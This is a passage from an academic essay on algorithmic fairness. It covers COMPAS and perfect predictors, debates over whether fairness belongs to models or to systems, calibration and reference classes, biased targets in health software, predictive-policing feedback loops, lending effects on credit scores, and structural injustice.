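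The distinction between a model and its use is useful but not always clear. The error rates in the COMPAS dispute depend on a cut-off that somebody chose, so they reflect a decision as well as a prediction. When a lending decision based on a credit score raises the borrower's chance of default, it changes the outcome that the model was supposed to predict.

### The perfect predictor

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome. If the outcome is a new arrest after release, a court tool that never makes a mistake flags 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. It satisfies both separation and sufficiency, because perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility result. The imperfect tool in the earlier example flagged the same number from each group, so if judges detain everyone flagged, perfect accuracy changes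 which people go to jail but not how many from each group.

Green uses a tool of this kind to argue that a model can satisfy both measures and still reproduce racial hierarchy. He says past and present discrimination has put Black Americans in conditions that make crime more likely, so detaining more of them punishes their communities for conditions that others imposed. Detention also makes conviction more likely and reduces later employment. Green grants that perfect prediction would help some low-risk Black defendants whom a judge might have stereotyped as dangerous, but he objects that it would make the high risk of other Black defendants look like a neutral fact about them.

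The arithmetic is not in dispute, but the moral conclusion also depends on the premises that oppression produced the gap in base rates and that these people should not bear the burden of detention. Suppose that group A consisted of people in their twenties and group B of people in their fifties. The table would be the same, but most people would find it much less troubling. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) similarly compares two algorithms that place the harms of error, such as unnecessary stops and fatal shootings, disproportionately on minorities. The two seem equally unfair by that standard, yet they seem morally different because one relies on data shaped by structural injustice.

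These pairs support the claim about knowledge only if the difference lies in the model's fairness. Green's opponents deny that it does. They can accept that the detentions are unjust but blame the society that produced the gap, or the law that permits preventive detention.

### Falling back on statistical parity

A defender of model-level measures can also reply that at least one test of the model does detect the inequality Green objects to. The perfect predictor fails statistical parity because it flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. But it could pass only by misclassifying some people, since the groups' actual rates differ.

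If the court still detains 700 people, parity requires 350 from each group. The court would release 150 people in group A who will be arrested again, and jail 150 people in group B whom the tool has correctly identified as no risk. The court could instead detain 200 from each group. Nobody would be jailed needlessly, but 300 people in group A would be released and arrested again, and some of their victims would probably live in the same neighbourhoods. Detaining 500 from each group would mean jailing 300 people in group B who would not be arrested again. All three policies violate both separation and sufficiency, and none of them changes the conditions that raised the risk in group A. Someone who opposes preventive detention may welcome the policy that releases the most people, but that objection supports detaining fewer people regardless of their group.

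A perfect predictor also fails parity when the groups differ only in age. Deciding when to insist on parity depends on knowing why the base rates differ, and the model's predictions don't contain that information. Equal allocation can also harm people unequally. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) imagine an algorithm that distributes police officers fairly between neighbourhoods. If encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, the same number of officers does more harm in neighbourhoods where more minorities live.

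### Drawing the boundary around the model

The best-known statement of the category claim is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). It argues that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that applying those words to a tool apart from its social context is a "category error". The paper traces this error to abstraction, the habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs while ignoring everything around it. Programmers could not work without abstraction, but the paper lists five ways it goes wrong when the goal is fairness.

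The "framing trap" is failing to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A developer may promise that a risk tool keeps racial disparity below a certain level, but the promise covers only the tool's recommendations, which judges follow inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Albright, who found that judges imposed cash bail against a tool's recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The "portability trap" is moving a tool from one setting to another on the assumption that it will still be fair. Programmers value reusable code, but even two courts may have different local problems.

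The "formalism trap" is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, but a formula that compares outcomes can't distinguish the two. The "ripple effect trap" is overlooking how a tool changes the people who use it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. Because the score measures the risk of new crimes and not rehabilitation, they may also come to care more about preventing crime than about rehabilitating people. The "solutionism trap" is assuming that the answer must involve technology. A team that starts from a model and works outwards has no reason to ask whether anyone should build the model.

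Kulynych and colleagues apply software engineering's distinction between requirements and specifications to fairness. A requirement describes what should be true in the world, for example that policing is fair, while a specification describes what the machine should do. A machine that meets its specification achieves the requirement only if certain assumptions about the world also hold. A fair specification may therefore produce an unfair result when developers wrongly assume that police treat everyone alike.

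All this supports the claim about knowledge more than the category claim. Road safety is a property of roads, drivers and laws together, but a car with bad brakes is still unsafe. Selbst and colleagues compare a fairness tool with a mobile phone, which is useless without a network, a charger and someone to call. The comparison is reasonable, but a phone can also be broken, and a model can likewise have faults of its own.

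### Narayanan's version

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) makes the most developed recent case for looking beyond the model. Narayanan co-wrote the textbook that contains *Classification*, an experience he describes as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not committed, and defendants might still have had no good way to challenge a score. Most of the research that followed ProPublica's report barely addressed either problem.

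Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that digitally adding a bookshelf behind the candidate raised the score. Software that rejected 70% of men and 70% of women at random would satisfy both statistical parity and separation. Narayanan thinks such tools demean applicants even if they treat every group alike. He also notes that employers mostly use them to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in retail and call centres, and seldom to hire software engineers. An audit of one tool cannot reveal that pattern, because it only compares people the tool assessed.

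These are good reasons not to treat a passed audit as proof of justice, but they don't show that the word "unfair" never applies to a model. Narayanan himself lists a few cases that people could adequately understand as discriminatory algorithms, including a résumé screener that Amazon scrapped after finding a gender bias. Someone who wanted to fix Amazon's hiring process would have had to examine the screener, even if they insisted that only the process could be unfair and that the screener was a faulty part of it. The category claim is therefore mostly about how to use a word. Narayanan's practical position is more moderate. He regards fairness measures as diagnostics that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, and opposes treating them as conditions that a model must satisfy.

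Whether people call a model "fair" can still matter. Selbst and colleagues warn of "rhetorical closure", in which people declare a problem solved and move on. A court that buys a "fair" tool may stop asking whether it should detain so many people.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends the opposite view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He argues that a prediction can be perfectly fair even if people put it to terrible use, and that most of the statistical measures are not requirements of fair prediction.

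He imagines giving everyone in a population a coin at random and then sending them at random to one of two rooms. The coins have different biases, and each carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to read the label, use it as the score, and predict heads whenever it is above one half. Nobody could do better, and the method ignores which room a person is in. Hedden then fills the rooms as follows, with coins landing heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

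| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The method violates separation, statistical parity, and sufficiency for its yes/no predictions. Of the eleven measures that Hedden collects from the literature, it satisfies only calibration within groups. The violations arise because room A has mostly clear cases, while room B has coins whose chance of heads is close to one half, which are harder to predict. The impossibility result does not explain them, since the base rates are equal. Because the method is plainly fair and still violates ten measures, Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. One counterexample is enough to show this, however artificial. He allows that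 a violation may still be evidence of unfairness.

An obvious objection is that rooms are unlike races, because nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being in a room does not affect one's coin. Hedden replies with a second case, which can use any well-calibrated prediction about people, such as whether they will reoffend, based on features that come from an unjust society. These people are then sent at random to two rooms. The algorithm may again violate the fairness measures, but it is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

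That is true, but the rooms in this second case are still not the groups that suffered the injustice, and the dispute is about groups whose treatment helps to explain their members' features. Under Hedden's own definition, an algorithm is unfair to someone in virtue of group membership only if membership causes or explains the treatment, and he notes that this can happen indirectly, through some other trait. If discrimination raised the rearrest rate in group A, then membership of group A partly explains who is in jail, even under the perfect predictor. Whether that makes the treatment unfair is still open, but nobody could apply the definition without knowing how society produced the features, which is close to the claim about knowledge.

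The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of another reply. A label describes the person's own coin, whereas most machine learning systems assess people using data about others. According to the summary, the measures may be necessary for some of the most widely used systems, though not for every automated decision.

### What a calibrated score means

Hedden thinks calibration may be a real requirement of fairness because it makes a given score equally strong evidence in every group. Without it, he argues, taking a score at face value would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

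Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, answers that people belong to many groups at once. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 out of 10 to people of two races, two ages and two sexes. The score is calibrated by race and by age, since 80% of the people who receive it have the outcome in each racial group and each age group. It is not calibrated by sex, since 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women have the outcome. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% when she is grouped with white people, 67.5% when grouped with women, and 70% when grouped with 20-year-old white women. Calibration by race does not show which figure applies to her.

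Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and have argued about it since the nineteenth century. Calibrating a score for more and smaller groups helps, but no imperfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group, because one could always form a group from the people it got wrong. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right reference class for every person could look up each person's probability directly and would not need the assurance of calibration. The difficulty doesn't appear in toy examples because the people in them have only one feature, such as the room they are in.

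Her argument undermines the claim that a calibrated score treats each individual fairly, though she says calibration still has some use. If a judge learns that a score overstates the risk for defendants of one race, that error is worth correcting, even if the corrected score does not settle how any one defendant should be treated. Lippert-Rasmussen raises a different objection in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, arguing that in ordinary hiring people do not regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

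The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a replacement in 2022, called base rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. In the running example, group A's average score would have to be 0.3 higher than group B's. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that this is a weaker condition than calibration, but that it still conflicts with separation. If x and y are again the average scores of people with and without the outcome, the same in both groups, the groups' average scores differ by

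(p_A − p_B) × (x − y).

For this to equal p_A − p_B when the base rates differ, x − y must be 1, which requires perfect prediction.

Eva supports his proposal with a case about car drivers, and Hu uses the same case against it. An algorithm scores drivers only by their credit rating, assigning a risk of 4 in 80 to those with good credit and 8 in 80 to those with bad credit. The true risk for young drivers is 3 in 80 whatever their credit. For old drivers it is 2 in 80 with good credit and 4 in 80 with bad. If the four types are equally common, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk, so base rate tracking holds. Calibration by age fails, because young drivers with a score of 4 in 80 have a higher true risk than old drivers with that score. Eva considers the algorithm fair overall because the errors cancel out. Hu objects that an old driver with good credit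 still gets the same score as a riskier young driver. She also thinks it unfair to sort young drivers by credit rating, which is unrelated to their driving risk.

Eva describes his criterion as a test of whether an algorithm is "intrinsically" fair, regardless of how people use it. But he does not apply it to every possible group. In his view, age matters because of its social, political, economic and historical importance, while the combination of age and credit rating does not. So even this test requires information about society, at least to choose the groups.

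### Models that are unjust before anyone uses them

Hedden mentions a 1995 incident that makes it harder to separate predictions cleanly from decisions. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman mistook him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers hold that such beliefs wrong a person even if nobody acts on them, and even if most of the Black men in the building really were staff. If they are right, a prediction can be objectionable in itself, contrary to the category claim. But this prediction would be objectionable because of the history of race in the United States.

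Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, build a theory that fits this combination. They reject the advice to forget about models and build just societies, and also the advice to measure performance and leave the social costs to politicians. They argue that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. If the software failed to recognise 10% of dark-skinned students and 1% of light-skinned ones, and retraining would change these figures to 3% and 1.2%, a company that declined to retrain it would be endorsing an unjust model, whatever a university did with the alerts.

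On this view Hedden's algorithm is not unjust, because the gap between the rooms is a statistical accident, neither room is disadvantaged, and nothing is at stake. Lazar and Stone argue that this judgement changes as one adds benefits and burdens, repeated rounds and a history of injustice. Because Hedden's example leaves these features out, it cannot show that they don't matter to fairness.

Lazar and Stone have practical reasons for judging predictions separately from decisions. A court that justifies a detention by citing a prediction would be arguing in a circle if the developers had already adjusted the prediction to produce the detentions they thought right. Engineers who build their own idea of a just society into a model may also bypass the voters. Lazar and Stone would therefore test a model over a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to those with the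 authority to make it.

The principle is a strong reason to reject the category claim. Judging a model still requires knowing its setting, because one has to know which groups are disadvantaged before comparing their error rates. The principle is vague in places, especially about how large a loss is "disproportionate". It also gives no grounds for calling the perfect predictor unfair, since nobody could improve on its performance for group A. Lazar and Stone would treat the 500 detentions as a question about just outcomes, which they say matter more than just predictions. Green's example is therefore evidence that a good prediction isn't enough, but it doesn't prove that the prediction was unfair.

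### Models with no single point of decision

All these arguments concern tools that score people for a known purpose. Narayanan's essay covers such tools but not generative AI. A general-purpose language model, which writes text in response to instructions, is not tied to a single decision. A recruiter may use it to rank applicants, a tenant to write to a landlord, and a caseworker to summarise a file. Separation and sufficiency compare predictions with outcomes, so they cannot be applied until somebody chooses a use, and some uses, such as writing a letter, involve no prediction to test.

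The fairness measures apply again once the recruiter tells the model to sort applicants into "interview" and "reject". But they then describe the model together with the recruiter's instructions and the applicants, so another recruiter who gives the same model different instructions may get quite different rates. A developer who certified the model as fair for every purpose would fall into the portability trap, because such a model is built to be used anywhere.

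A developer can still test a model before release, though such tests are better at finding unfairness than at ruling it out. It can submit pairs of identical CVs under men's and women's names and compare the ratings. It can also check whether the model misunderstands questions more often in one dialect than in another, which is the kind of gap that Lazar and Stone's principle covers. A model that marks women down for their names would be a risk in almost any recruiter's hands. But a recruiter may ask for ten years of unbroken employment, and even a model that treats every name alike will then reject many women who took time off to raise children.

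Unfairness doesn't always involve a decision about someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses search engines, which mostly supply information. Safiya Noble found that searches for "Black girls" returned largely pornography. Latanya Sweeney found that results about an arrest record came up 25% more often when the first name in a search sounded Black than when it sounded white. Language models also supply information, so a developer can check their answers for similar patterns without knowing who will read them.

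Fairness also depends on how many institutions use a model. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider a lending tool that penalizes applicants for an irrelevant trait, such as a first name that a few defaulters happened to share. A person with that name can borrow elsewhere if only one bank uses the tool, but not if every bank uses it or uses tools trained on the same flawed data. Creel and Hellman argue that this exclusion is what wrongs her, not the arbitrariness of the rule. The same could happen to job applicants if most employers screened them with one language model. Testing the model before release would give the same result however many employers later adopted it.

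## How past injustice enters the data and grows through use

Green's perfect predictor makes no mistakes about the outcome it predicts, but real models learn from records that injustice can distort before training starts. A developer may choose a target variable that understates one group's needs, or police may record one group's offences more often than another's. A model's decisions can then change the records it learns from next, or the lives of the people it scores. Model-level fairness measures detect only some of these problems.

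### Predicting cost instead of need

Many large health systems in the United States use software to help choose which patients with complex needs get extra attention and resources. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published a study of one such product in *Science* in 2019. Hospitals and insurers use such tools on more than 200 million people in the country, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

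The product gave each patient a risk score. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those between the 55th and 96th could join if their doctor supported it. Obermeyer and his colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

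The cause was the target variable. The product predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. That is broadly true, but Black patients receive less treatment than equally ill white patients, so they cost less. Suppose each chronic illness costs $1,000 a year to treat, and white patients get treatment for all their illnesses while Black patients get it for four in five. A Black patient with five illnesses then costs $4,000, the same as a white patient with four, and a model that predicts cost gives them the same score.

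The model predicted cost well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the model would have passed a calibration check against cost, but it would have failed the same check against the number of illnesses. Statistical parity doesn't depend on the target variable, but it wouldn't have shown whether the model was fair either, because selecting an equal share of each group selects too few patients from whichever group is sicker.

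The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The researchers measured bias by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. The new target reduced this bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to HealthExec. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers limited their conclusions to one algorithm at one academic medical centre, although the manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the bias was specific to that centre.

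This is good evidence that developers can reduce an injustice by changing a model. It also suggests that the fault lay less in the fairness measures than in testing them against whatever outcome was already recorded. But the new target may have a similar weakness. Patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed, so people with poor access to care may also have fewer conditions on record. Six years after the study, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, still found few substantive attempts to address bias in health data itself, as opposed to models and thresholds. They propose a metric for doing so, AEquity, based on how a model's performance changes as it receives more training data.

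### Unequal recording

Using arrests to stand in for offences is an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls measurement error. Such error is of special moral concern when it is larger for one group than for another.

Suppose 200 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit an offence, and police arrest half of the offenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B. The records show 100 offenders in A and 50 in B. A tool that predicted these arrests perfectly would flag those people, and would satisfy both separation and sufficiency when tested against arrests. But it would miss 50% of the actual offenders in group A and 75% of those in group B. If judges detain everyone flagged, group A will have twice as many people in jail as group B for the same conduct. An audit against arrest records can't reveal this, because those records leave out the offenders who weren't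 arrested.

Unequal recording can also give developers a false excuse. The recorded base rates are 10% and 5%, although the true rates are equal. The developer of a less accurate tool could cite the impossibility result and claim that the different base rates made unequal error rates unavoidable.

Figures from Oakland, California, suggest how large the gap in recording can be. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) compares the district with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen district that had seven. It also uses estimates of drug use that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had built from public health data, which implied 3.69 drug incidents a day in the first district and 2.36 in the second. The police records therefore differed by a factor of 87, while estimated drug use differed by a factor of less than two. The estimates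 are rough because they come from a simulated population, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap of that size.

For this reason, Sandra Mayson and others object to using arrest records in risk tools. One alternative is to count only arrests for violent crime, which probably depend less on where police patrol. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because many violent crimes also go unsolved.

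Comparing groups works better when testers can learn the true answer without relying on the biased record. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial recognition worked less well for women than for men and for darker faces than for lighter ones, and worst for dark-skinned women. Testers know who is in each photograph, so the error rates revealed the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru blamed training data with too few women and dark-skinned people, and that disparity has since shrunk. But adding photographs isn't always enough. Other researchers traced some of the errors about women to celebrity photographs in the training data. Female celebrities wear more make-up than most women, and the software had learned to treat make-up as a sign that someone was female.

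### When patrols create the records

A gap in the records can last, or grow, once police use those records to decide where to go. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 crimes on record in district A and 40 in district B. The police have ten patrols, and each finds two crimes a week wherever it goes. The result after ten weeks depends on how they allocate the patrols:

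| | At the start | Patrols split in proportion to records | All patrols to the district with more records |
|---|---|---|---|
| On record in A | 60 | 180 | 260 |
| On record in B | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| A's share | 60% | 60% | 87% |

With a proportional split, six patrols find 12 crimes a week in A and four find eight in B. New records stay in the ratio of 60 to 40, so the original error is never corrected. If every patrol goes to A, nobody looks for crime in B again. In either case, the forecast would match newly recorded crime, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. Under the proportional split, a better check is the number of crimes found per patrol, which is two in both districts.

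Ensign and colleagues add chance to this process with an urn, a standard model in probability theory. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one district and black balls for recorded crimes in the other. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the district that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

When the two districts have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start. More years of policing do not bring it closer to one half, each district's true share of crime. The value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share averages 60% and usually lies between 50% and 70%.

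Unequal crime rates make the outcome more extreme. If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district should get about 52% of the visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that its share of visits approaches 100% in the long run. This can take a very long time, because in this urn the first district's records grow roughly as the 10/11 power of the second's. If each district starts with 50 records, the second needs more than a trillion before its share reaches 90%.

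The drift is much faster when the crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues examine PredPol, a commercial forecasting product that relies on recent records. To imitate this, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and they used the Oakland estimates as the true crime rates. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn was heading towards sending every patrol to the district with the most crime. Based on the estimated rates, that district should have received only 57% of patrols when paired with the second-busiest district, and 61% when paired with the randomly chosen one.

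Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports get half the weight and residents report crime at its true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busiest district 60% of patrols instead of 57% in one case, and 66% instead of 61% in another. These errors are modest, but the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate is optimistic. Reporting varies by area and type of crime, and residents have little reason to report someone's drug use.

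The correction is to count a smaller share of the crimes police find in a district the more often they visit it. In the urn model, the police draw a second ball after finding a crime, and add a new one only if the two colours differ. In the example of ten patrols, this keeps 40% of the 12 crimes found in A and 60% of the eight found in B, or 4.8 each. The records then grow equally, and each district's share moves towards one half. Ensign and colleagues also filtered the data going into PredPol in this way, without changing the software. Over 300 simulated year-long runs, the original forecasts varied wildly, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio.

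The correction works if patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers in A stop people for conduct that officers in B ignore, the extra stops still enter the data as extra crime. Ensign and colleagues say the correction may fail in that case.

### Loans that lower credit scores

A model can also harm people by changing their circumstances, even when it satisfies a fairness measure. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study a bank that lends to two groups according to credit scores. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default.

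Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. A loan then raises an applicant's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two in three. A bank that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan is stricter, and lends only above five in six. Now take 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, twenty have a 75% chance, and sixty have a 40% chance. The group's average score changes as follows when the bank lends to the safest applicants first:

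| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.3 |
| 60% | +2.3 |
| 70% | −3.8 |

If the bank would otherwise lend to 70% of the other group, and each of those borrowers has a 90% chance of repaying, statistical parity forces it to refuse good customers or accept bad risks. When the disadvantaged group makes up less than about 13% of applicants, the bank makes the most money by lending to 70% of both groups. This satisfies statistical parity, but the group the measure should protect ends up with lower scores.

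Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. Statistical parity can raise, lower or not change a group's average score. So can equal approval rates among people who would repay, which is half of separation. Neither measure is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equal approval rates among those who would repay can lead a bank to lend less to that group than it would with no fairness rule. Without a fairness rule, a profit-seeking bank never lowers the group's average score as long as its approval cutoff is stricter than the borrower's break-even point, as in the example.

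The fairness measures do better when past injustice has distorted the scores. If the bank underestimates how many people in the group would repay, it lends them too little, so a rule that increases lending is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest replacing fairness measures with a rule that raises the group's average score as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, that means lending to 40%, which costs the bank as much as it earns on ten repaid loans. This approach depends on accurately forecasting what a loan does to each borrower, and on credit scores being a good guide to borrowers' welfare.

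Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use a similar model and reach a more hopeful result. They ask whether giving more weight to fairness can benefit both a bank and its applicants when people return for a second loan. A loan at the bank's break-even point costs it nothing on average. If the borrower repays, the next loan is profitable, and if the borrower defaults, the bank can refuse next time. The bank therefore gains by lending to people slightly below its usual threshold.

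They tested this on American credit-score data with 500,000 simulated applicants, assuming that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. In Liu's model, a refusal leaves the score unchanged. When repayment raised the score by 75 points and default lowered it by 150, any policy that gave fairness less than about 19% of the total weight could be replaced by a fairer one that made the bank, the disadvantaged group or both better off, and neither worse off. At that weight, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580, while the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. The result depends on defining fairness as reducing rejections in the worse-off group. When the aim was to close the gap between groups, the policy also rejected more white applicants, who were the majority, and the bank lost least by ignoring fairness.

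These findings limit Liu's warning without refuting it. Applicants with a 75% chance of repaying tend to benefit from a lower threshold, while those with a 40% chance tend to be harmed by it. Valdrighi and colleagues also measure success by the bank's losses and the number of rejections, so a policy can succeed on both measures while borrowers' scores fall. In both papers, the bank can set a different threshold for each racial group, which lending law may forbid.

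Their most troubling result came from a simulation in which repayment never raised a score and default lowered it by 150 points. Lending to more Black applicants made them less likely, on average, to repay in future. But the lender's measured accuracy improved, because it now correctly refused people whose scores had fallen after its own loans, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the harm.

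### What is wrong with accurate data

Even with correct records and no data on race, an accurate lending model will give Black applicants lower scores on average, because the average Black American has less wealth and a lower income than the average white American. If past discrimination caused these gaps, the bank's decisions pass on its effects.

Deborah Hellman argues that people who deal with victims of injustice have a moral reason not to carry that injustice forward or into other areas of life. She calls it "compounding injustice" when someone makes an earlier wrong worse by treating its effects as a reason to disadvantage the victim again. For example, if an employer underpaid a woman because of her race, and a bank refuses her a mortgage because of her low savings, discrimination at work also keeps her from buying a home. Hellman thinks the bank has a moral reason to act differently,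 though she accepts that its need to get its money back can outweigh that reason.

Hellman's principle adds something to the ordinary duty not to harm people, at least for those who agree that refusing the woman is worse than refusing a man who has the same savings because he gambled away the rest. Refusal does each of them the same harm, so the ordinary duty treats the cases alike, while Hellman's principle gives the bank an extra reason to help the woman. The principle also applies where the ordinary duty may not, since a refused applicant is usually no worse off than before she applied, and banks have no general duty to lend. Others will say that the woman's employer owes her the money, and that the bank has done nothing wrong by judging her present finances.

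The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson appeals to harm instead, arguing that society suffers when wealth and poverty follow lines such as race, and that banks have a reason not to reinforce the pattern. If an employer cheats a single worker who belongs to no disadvantaged group, only Hellman's reason applies. Only Eidelson's would apply to a racial wealth gap that had somehow arisen without any wrongdoing.

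Hellman's principle is less useful for deciding what to do. Suppose past discrimination has left an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying. Refusing her compounds the injustice, because the bank treats an effect of discrimination as a reason to disadvantage her. But in the earlier example, a loan would lower her credit score by 60 points on average. The principle counts in favour of a loan that will probably hurt her, and the bank will see a reason to hesitate only if it also considers ordinary harm. A smaller loan or help with repayments might be better than either option, but the bank would have to compare the consequences to decide.

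### Evidence that depends on injustice

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Michele Loi, Marcello Di Bello and Nicolò Cangiotti raise a different problem for Hellman. They compare two systems that tell police where to go. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. If segregation and poverty have concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems send more police there and put more innocent residents at risk. Both therefore compound injustice in Hellman's sense, yet many people find the forecast more troubling.

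Error rates don't explain the difference either. Police could demand stronger evidence before acting on a forecast, until both systems had the same false positive rate, and the forecast would still seem worse. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti think the reason is that the forecast is informative only because of structural injustice. They propose a test with four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
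2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without it.
4. Ask whether the evidence would still be informative there.

Historical crime records fail the test in their example. Redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority areas, led to segregation, which brought disinvestment, poor schools and unemployment, and these led to concentrated poverty and crime. Without that history, the locations of past crimes would do little to predict future ones. Camera footage passes because a camera would record an attacker in a just society too. Some forecasts also pass, because even in a just society thieves would work in crowded stations, and a series of burglaries on one street would be a reason to expect another.

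Evidence that fails the test can still be used, but it calls for more caution when it is used to punish or restrict people. Failing the test is also an additional reason to use the evidence to help them. Records of past crime could guide street lighting or mediation programmes instead of patrols. If unstable housing predicts that a treatment will fail because patients miss appointments, a hospital should offer transport or help with housing instead of withholding the drug. If diabetes makes the drug less effective, the evidence passes the test even where injustice caused the diabetes, because the biological effect would be the same in a just world.

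Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti answer the objection that nobody can know what a just world would be like by arguing that people need only reasonable confidence, and that some cases are clear. Without segregation, a postcode would probably not predict creditworthiness, while witnesses in a just world would still see people running from crimes. A harder problem is that evidence can depend partly on injustice. They reject crime records because the records' value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies. That standard would rule out a great deal of evidence about people. If evidence were ruled out only when it would lose all its value in a just society, a defendant's previous convictions might be allowed, since some people would probably still reoffend, but the paper suggests that convictions could well be ruled out.

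The test also misses some of the harm that injustice does through data, because it identifies evidence that injustice has made informative but not evidence that injustice has made less reliable. Healthcare costs, for example, would still indicate illness if everyone received equal treatment, and more reliably than they do now. Cost therefore passes the test as evidence of need, although relying on it led the product that Obermeyer studied to pass over sick Black patients.

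## Oppression and structural injustice as accounts of harm

Anyone who applies the test that Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti propose must be able to recognise structural injustice. Iris Marion Young developed the idea without algorithms in mind, and her best-known example is about a woman looking for an apartment.

### A tenant wronged by no one in particular

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move because a developer is converting her building into condominiums. Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and commutes more than three hours a day by bus. The few apartments for rent near the mall are too expensive, and cheaper ones are so far away that she spends her savings on the down payment for a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment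 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there usually do, which she can't pay after buying the car. She and her children may become homeless.

Sandy has done nothing wrong, and nobody in the story treats her badly. One agent even goes out of his way to help her. Her situation also differs from the bad luck of being struck by lightning, because a housing market like this one predictably leaves some people without a decent home they can afford. Young concludes that Sandy suffers an injustice for which nobody in particular is to blame, and which results from the ordinary conduct of renters, buyers, lenders, developers, planners and many others. Young concedes that some people would dispute this, and assumes for the rest of the lecture that Sandy's situation is unjust.

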